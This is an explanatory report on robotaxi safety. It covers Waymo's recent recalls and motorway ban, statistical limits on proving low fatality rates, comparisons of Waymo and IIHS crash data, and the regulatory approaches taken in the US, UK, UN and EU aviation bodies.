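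Eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which relies on the car site Carscoops's description of the recall filings. Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain on 6 November to keep them away from such lanes, but another three entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

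Earlier that month a Waymo had also tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned driverless Waymos from all California motorways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended motorway driving in its other markets.

The recall over officers' signals followed a collision in May. A Waymo recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. It had stopped applying the instruction while the officer was out of view, much as Uber's software in Tempe had discarded its record of a pedestrian's earlier movements.

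In several of these cases the car detected the bus, the water or the officer but gave priority to something else, such as keeping out of the way of a bus or continuing when the road looked clear. The Cruise car likewise prioritized leaving the lane over staying still. Better sensors would not correct wrong priorities, and a domain that lists only roads and weather does not reveal them.

### The case for widening in steps

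Operators argue that a narrow domain made it possible to drive with nobody on board. A company can map one district in detail, learn its junctions and keep a recovery team nearby, then add more streets, higher speeds or worse weather as evidence accumulates. Waymo carried employees, journalists and other guests on motorways for more than a year before offering those rides to paying customers in late 2025, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Regulators can add their own steps. Waymo applied on 28 January 2026 to carry passengers in more of California and in a new vehicle, the Ojai, and CPUC (2026) approved the change on 14 August.

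Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, November 2026) and has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The company says it gives over half a million rides a week, which works out to about 16 a day for each of the 4,488 cars in its latest recalls. Growth may have slowed, because Waymo already claimed 500,000 rides a week in May, when it was aiming for a million during 2026 (Miami Herald). Zoox and Tesla operate on a smaller scale. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

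Granting permission in steps also lets a regulator withdraw it one step at a time. When the DMV found motorway driving unsafe, it banned only that, and Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. In 2023 it had suspended Cruise's driverless operations throughout the state. A regulator will probably act sooner if it can impose a smaller penalty, and a company has less to lose by reporting a fault.

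The motorway record gives weaker support to the idea that each step reveals problems before the next. After more than a year of guest rides, Waymo's cars drove into construction zones 13 times in April and May, then 11 more times after a software update. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly, so their error rate is unknown. Road workers were the most exposed, and they had not chosen to take part in the trial.

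The temporary limits of 6 November also show that it is much harder to exclude a condition than a place. Cars can follow a ban on motorways because they already have the motorways' locations. To follow a ban on closed lanes, a car must either receive notice of the closure or recognise the cones, and recognising cones was the original problem. Road authorities could help by publishing closures in machine-readable form, though crews sometimes move cones without reporting it.

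The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo says that until then it will keep testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel.

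## How much evidence certification needs

Before California lets driverless Waymos back on its motorways, it needs more evidence about rare events than about common ones. A test car can pass hundreds of traffic cones in a day. But American drivers cover more than 90 million miles for each road death, so a test fleet could drive for years without showing whether it kills more or fewer people than they do.

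### Miles without a death

If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−r × n). That chance falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. A fleet that drives 3/r miles without a death therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that its true death rate is below r.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate is no higher, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. If somebody dies during the test, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim.

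| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Fleets safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only about a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has about a 74 per cent chance. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

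Assessing more frequent events takes far fewer miles. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. But a fleet with few minor collisions can still have a rare fault that kills people, so a low rate of them is only indirect evidence about deaths.

### One failure in a billion hours

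Aviation uses a much stricter figure. In the 1970s, when NASA was studying airliners that would need computers to keep them stable, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first proposed that the control system should be as reliable as the wings and never fail. Engineers could not design to that requirement. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the FAA agreed in a one-page memo of May 1974 to accept an analysis predicting one failure in a billion flight hours for each condition that would prevent a safe landing.

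Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 why testing alone cannot confirm such a figure. By the rule above, confirming it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

Redundancy would greatly reduce the testing needed if engineers could prove that the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, and testing each program would take just 300,000 hours. In a 1986 experiment, however, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. To rule out shared failures by testing, engineers would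 have to run the programs together for the same three billion hours.

Robotaxis have far less experience than that. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring fleets that move into new conditions, puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles in December 2025. Waymo put the total at 271.3 million miles by June 2026, or about 14 million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. At the pace of early 2026, the company would need 300 years to reach three billion hours.

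### When the software or the city changes

These calculations assume that the same system keeps driving in the same conditions. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. It says that recent driving makes up most of the total. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it gives less information about the latest release.

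In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. If a new release drives that far without a serious-injury crash, the rule of three puts its rate of such crashes below about 0.18 per million miles. That limit is barely below the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's comparison, and it is too high to show that the release matches the fleet's overall rate of about 0.01.

Minor injuries would give an earlier warning. At its past rate, the fleet would have about 11 crashes a month with any reported injury, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out. However, the release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses caused no known collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. Developers also have to count broken traffic rules, near misses and requests for help, and rerun past situations in simulation.

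A new city can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. Cummings warned in IEEE Spectrum that a model trained on one city's buses may become unreliable in a city with different buses. Motorways are an even bigger change. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about the roads from which California has banned its driverless cars.

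*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes an argument by Bishop and colleagues that "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators build up confidence in a system while it is in use, is inevitable. An early claim of safety has a real chance of being wrong, so they calculate how to limit the risk during a gradual deployment. A company might start with ten cars and add more only after enough safe miles. This limits the harm from a wrong claim, but earlier miles should count for less after each major change to the software or the operating area.

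### The robotaxi crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison with human drivers, covering Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers get data on Waymo's crashes from reports that NHTSA requires, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. They adjust the human crash rate to reflect where in each city Waymo drives most, and include every crash with contact, whoever was at fault.

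| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

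The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. But they had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, a reduction of only about half from the expected 169. These rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

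Waymo has a stake in these results, although its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered from 2021 to 2024.

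People often do not report small collisions to the police, whereas robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact. The three IIHS researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted the 22 per cent for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent). The rate of crashes with known non-fatal injuries was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent).

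#### What researchers dispute

The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars crash less often, but their human benchmarks differ greatly. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo includes crashes not reported to the police, which raises its rate by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole built-up area. The estimated reduction in San Francisco is 90 per cent with Waymo's benchmark and about 76 per cent with the IIHS one. Waymo's adjustment makes sense, but the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on the benchmark.

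Critics also object to comparing new cars full of sensors with all human drivers, some of them drunk or distracted and many in old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think such comparisons mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent cars and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general, so new equipment explains little of the difference. No comparable study isolates sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

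In 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS researchers counted, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure, which helps to explain the lower injury rate. Empty cars cannot explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

Some questions remain open because the crash counts are small. The IIHS estimate for cyclists is 19 per cent above the human rate, but it rests on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62 per cent lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's newer and larger count shows 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists. In 2023 Cummings wrote that self-driving cars were hit from behind about twice as often as cars with human drivers. But in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often, although the uncertainty range just includes no difference.

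Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argues more broadly that dashboards that report totals can serve as public relations and play down traffic jams and unusual failures, according to Infobae. The delayed ambulance in San Francisco would not appear in any of the figures above.

Other companies are much harder to judge because they publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that somebody might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, which does not require mileage. This method can show that one type makes up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human crashes, but not whether robotaxis crash less often.

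IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". He also criticised the federal data, because his researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions one by one. This will become impractical as fleets grow. The researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage.

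### Serious injuries and deaths

The evidence on serious injuries is now strong for Waymo's service on city streets. Its cars had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference that chance cannot explain. But with so few crashes, missing records can change the result. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and leaves the severity unknown if it cannot get one. If two unclassified crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91 per cent instead of 95.

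Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe died after running into the back of another Waymo. Neither crash suggests bad driving by the Waymo, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both.

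The result also depends on what researchers count. The figure of 1.09 is deaths per 100 million miles driven, but a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, and many deaths occur in crashes involving two or more vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding motorways. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the two crashes above are the only ones, Waymo's rate is about a third of the human rate, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 96 per cent below the human rate to 20 per cent above it.

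The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. This is weak evidence, because a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

Simulation can add some evidence. Waymo reports that when its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software would not speed or drive drunk. Reconstructing past crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only software would cause, such as one in which the car drives on with a person underneath.

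### Three routes to approval

Since no company can drive enough miles before launch, regulators need other evidence. They can prescribe how engineers build the system, ask the developer for an argument that it is safe, or let the developer certify it and step in when something goes wrong. Many approval systems mix these methods.

#### Prescribed development and redundancy

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Manufacturers duplicate the computers so that no single fault can disable them all. They inject faults to see how the computers respond, and use mathematical models to predict how often the whole system will fail. For the most critical software, developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and test every decision in that code.

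Communications of the ACM recommends a similar approach for cars, with less expensive redundancy. The closest comparison is with the automatic landing systems of early jumbo jets, which only had to keep working after a fault for the few minutes of an approach, much as a car has to keep working until it reaches the kerb.

According to the column, automated cars a hundred times safer than average drivers would still kill 365 people a year in the United States if they did all the driving, whereas fly-by-wire systems had caused no deaths in more than 25 years. That record excludes some accidents in which people and automation failed together, such as the loss of Air France Flight 447.

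This route works well for steering motors and brake computers but much less well for machine-learned perception. A neural network's program is a short series of multiplications, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Testing it with one picture can run nearly every line of code without showing how the network will respond to the next picture. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "recognise a cyclist" to particular numbers. Duplicating the computer does not help if every copy runs the same network and makes the same error.

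#### A safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and mistakes that the developer must consider, calls for an independent assessment, and requires measurements in service that would show if a claim was wrong. For example, if the safety case claims that the car detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians at a certain distance, the company has to keep checking that figure on the road. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular sensor.

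A safety case for learned perception has to cover where the training data came from, which conditions the data leave out, how the network performs on separate test data and what happens when it is wrong. Nuclear engineers can often avoid part of this work by putting a simple guard, such as a strong glovebox, around the robot. A road vehicle has no equivalent, so much more of its safety case depends on perception.

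Simulation can support the argument if it matches reality. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project to verify a robot that grasps space debris. In tests on a physical rig, the robot did not fully meet some requirements that it had appeared to meet in simulation. The workshop report concludes that engineers have still not solved the general problem of assuring autonomous systems.

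A safety case also depends on the honesty of the people who write and review it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, partly because those responsible assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could make the same mistake, which is a strong reason to have outsiders review its safety case.

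#### Self-certification and recalls

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need approval before selling them. Those standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether an automated system can recognise a pedestrian. A company can therefore launch machine-learned perception without showing a federal regulator how well it works. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk.

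This lets companies improve quickly, and a remote update can repair thousands of cars within days. But a recall comes after the fault has appeared on public roads, and it works only if the regulator learns the truth. Cruise gave an incomplete account of its 2023 crash. An article in Communications of the ACM compares this approach to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, where self-certification let Boeing classify the software involved in two crashes as not critical to safety.

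### Demonstrations and maturity

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) argues that companies mistake impressive demonstrations for finished products. She puts driverless cars at level 6 on NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, such as a sunny, well-marked road in Arizona. At level 7, a system close to its final form has worked in the conditions it will face in service, which for a widely sold car include snow, glare and faded lane markings.

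A system is only as mature as its least mature part. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying for 50 years, but Cummings puts its new control software at only level 5 or 6. Driverless cars have a related problem because their sensors keep changing, and engineers have to retrain and recalibrate the software for each new one. She also cites a US government audit of weapons programmes that had claimed level 7 but were at level 6. The audit found that 60 per cent of their cost growth came after production began.

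Her deeper objection is to machine learning itself. A driver who sees a stop sign half hidden by leaves fills in the rest from experience, but a network that has learned patterns of edges and colours may not. Researchers have put four stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry reversed slowly into a driverless shuttle. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back away, as another driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for that situation. Developers can add examples of each new problem, but Cummings doubts they can ever collect enough. She concludes that such systems should not do safety-critical work without significant human oversight.

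Five years later, Waymo's record is good evidence against applying that conclusion to its city service. Its cars have driven more than 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is far more than a demonstration. Remote assistants provide some oversight, but they cannot react in time to prevent most collisions. Her warning is more convincing for new conditions. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and into closed motorway lanes after years of good results elsewhere, so a company needs to show that its system is mature for each kind of road and weather separately.

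Supporters of faster deployment reply that delay also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, models the effects of allowing automated cars in the United States once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Waymo uses this study to argue against waiting for perfection. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record.

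Waymo's own figures suggest that if human drivers replaced its fleet for a year at the pace of early 2026, they would have about 40 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is a strong argument against suspending a service with a proven record, but weak support for a new company or a new kind of road, because the estimate is based on the assumption that the cars are already safer, and the dispute is about whether anyone has shown this. Delay need not stop development. Waymo can keep testing on California's motorways with specialists at the wheel, as long as it makes sure that they watch the road. Cummings herself accepts that demanding perfection could hold back useful systems, such as slow shuttles in protected places.

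### The rules in December 2026

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 combines a safety case with audits and tests by an approval authority. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Members have six months from formal notification to object, so the regulation could not bind any member before late December. The United States is not a party to the agreement and keeps its own system.

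Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of the approval system is not yet in force. In June 2025 ministers said they would allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring in the rest of the system in the second half of 2027. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the American crash comparisons use, which is the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

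The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a person or works in a team with one, and leaves more advanced automation for later. Developers must define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent them, and freeze the model before it enters service. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning such guidance into formal specifications.

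| Rules | Remote supervision | Operating limits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | National law decides who may operate the vehicle | Manufacturer defines them and shows that the system responds when it reaches them | Manufacturer monitors vehicles in use and reports serious events |
| UK Act | A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board | The authorisation states permitted places and circumstances | Regulators can demand information; hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime |
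| US federal | No general standard | Company sets them | Crash reports to NHTSA |
| California | A communication link and trained remote staff | DMV permit states roads and conditions | Collision reports to the DMV; stoppage reports |
| EASA guidance | A person keeps a role at the levels covered so far | Developer defines them for each learned component | Aviation's existing duty to report safety events |

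The British duty of candour most directly addresses the kind of failure seen at Cruise, because under it a company cannot safely leave regulators to discover the worst fact themselves. California has the most experience of changing operating limits in steps. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules.

NHTSA's US crash data still do not distinguish a remote person who was steering the car from one who was only advising it, according to Teoh and colleagues, so researchers cannot use the data to compare the safety of the two arrangements. In June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold for reports. This excludes many trivial scrapes and makes the data easier to compare with police records, but it also excludes some early signs of a fault.
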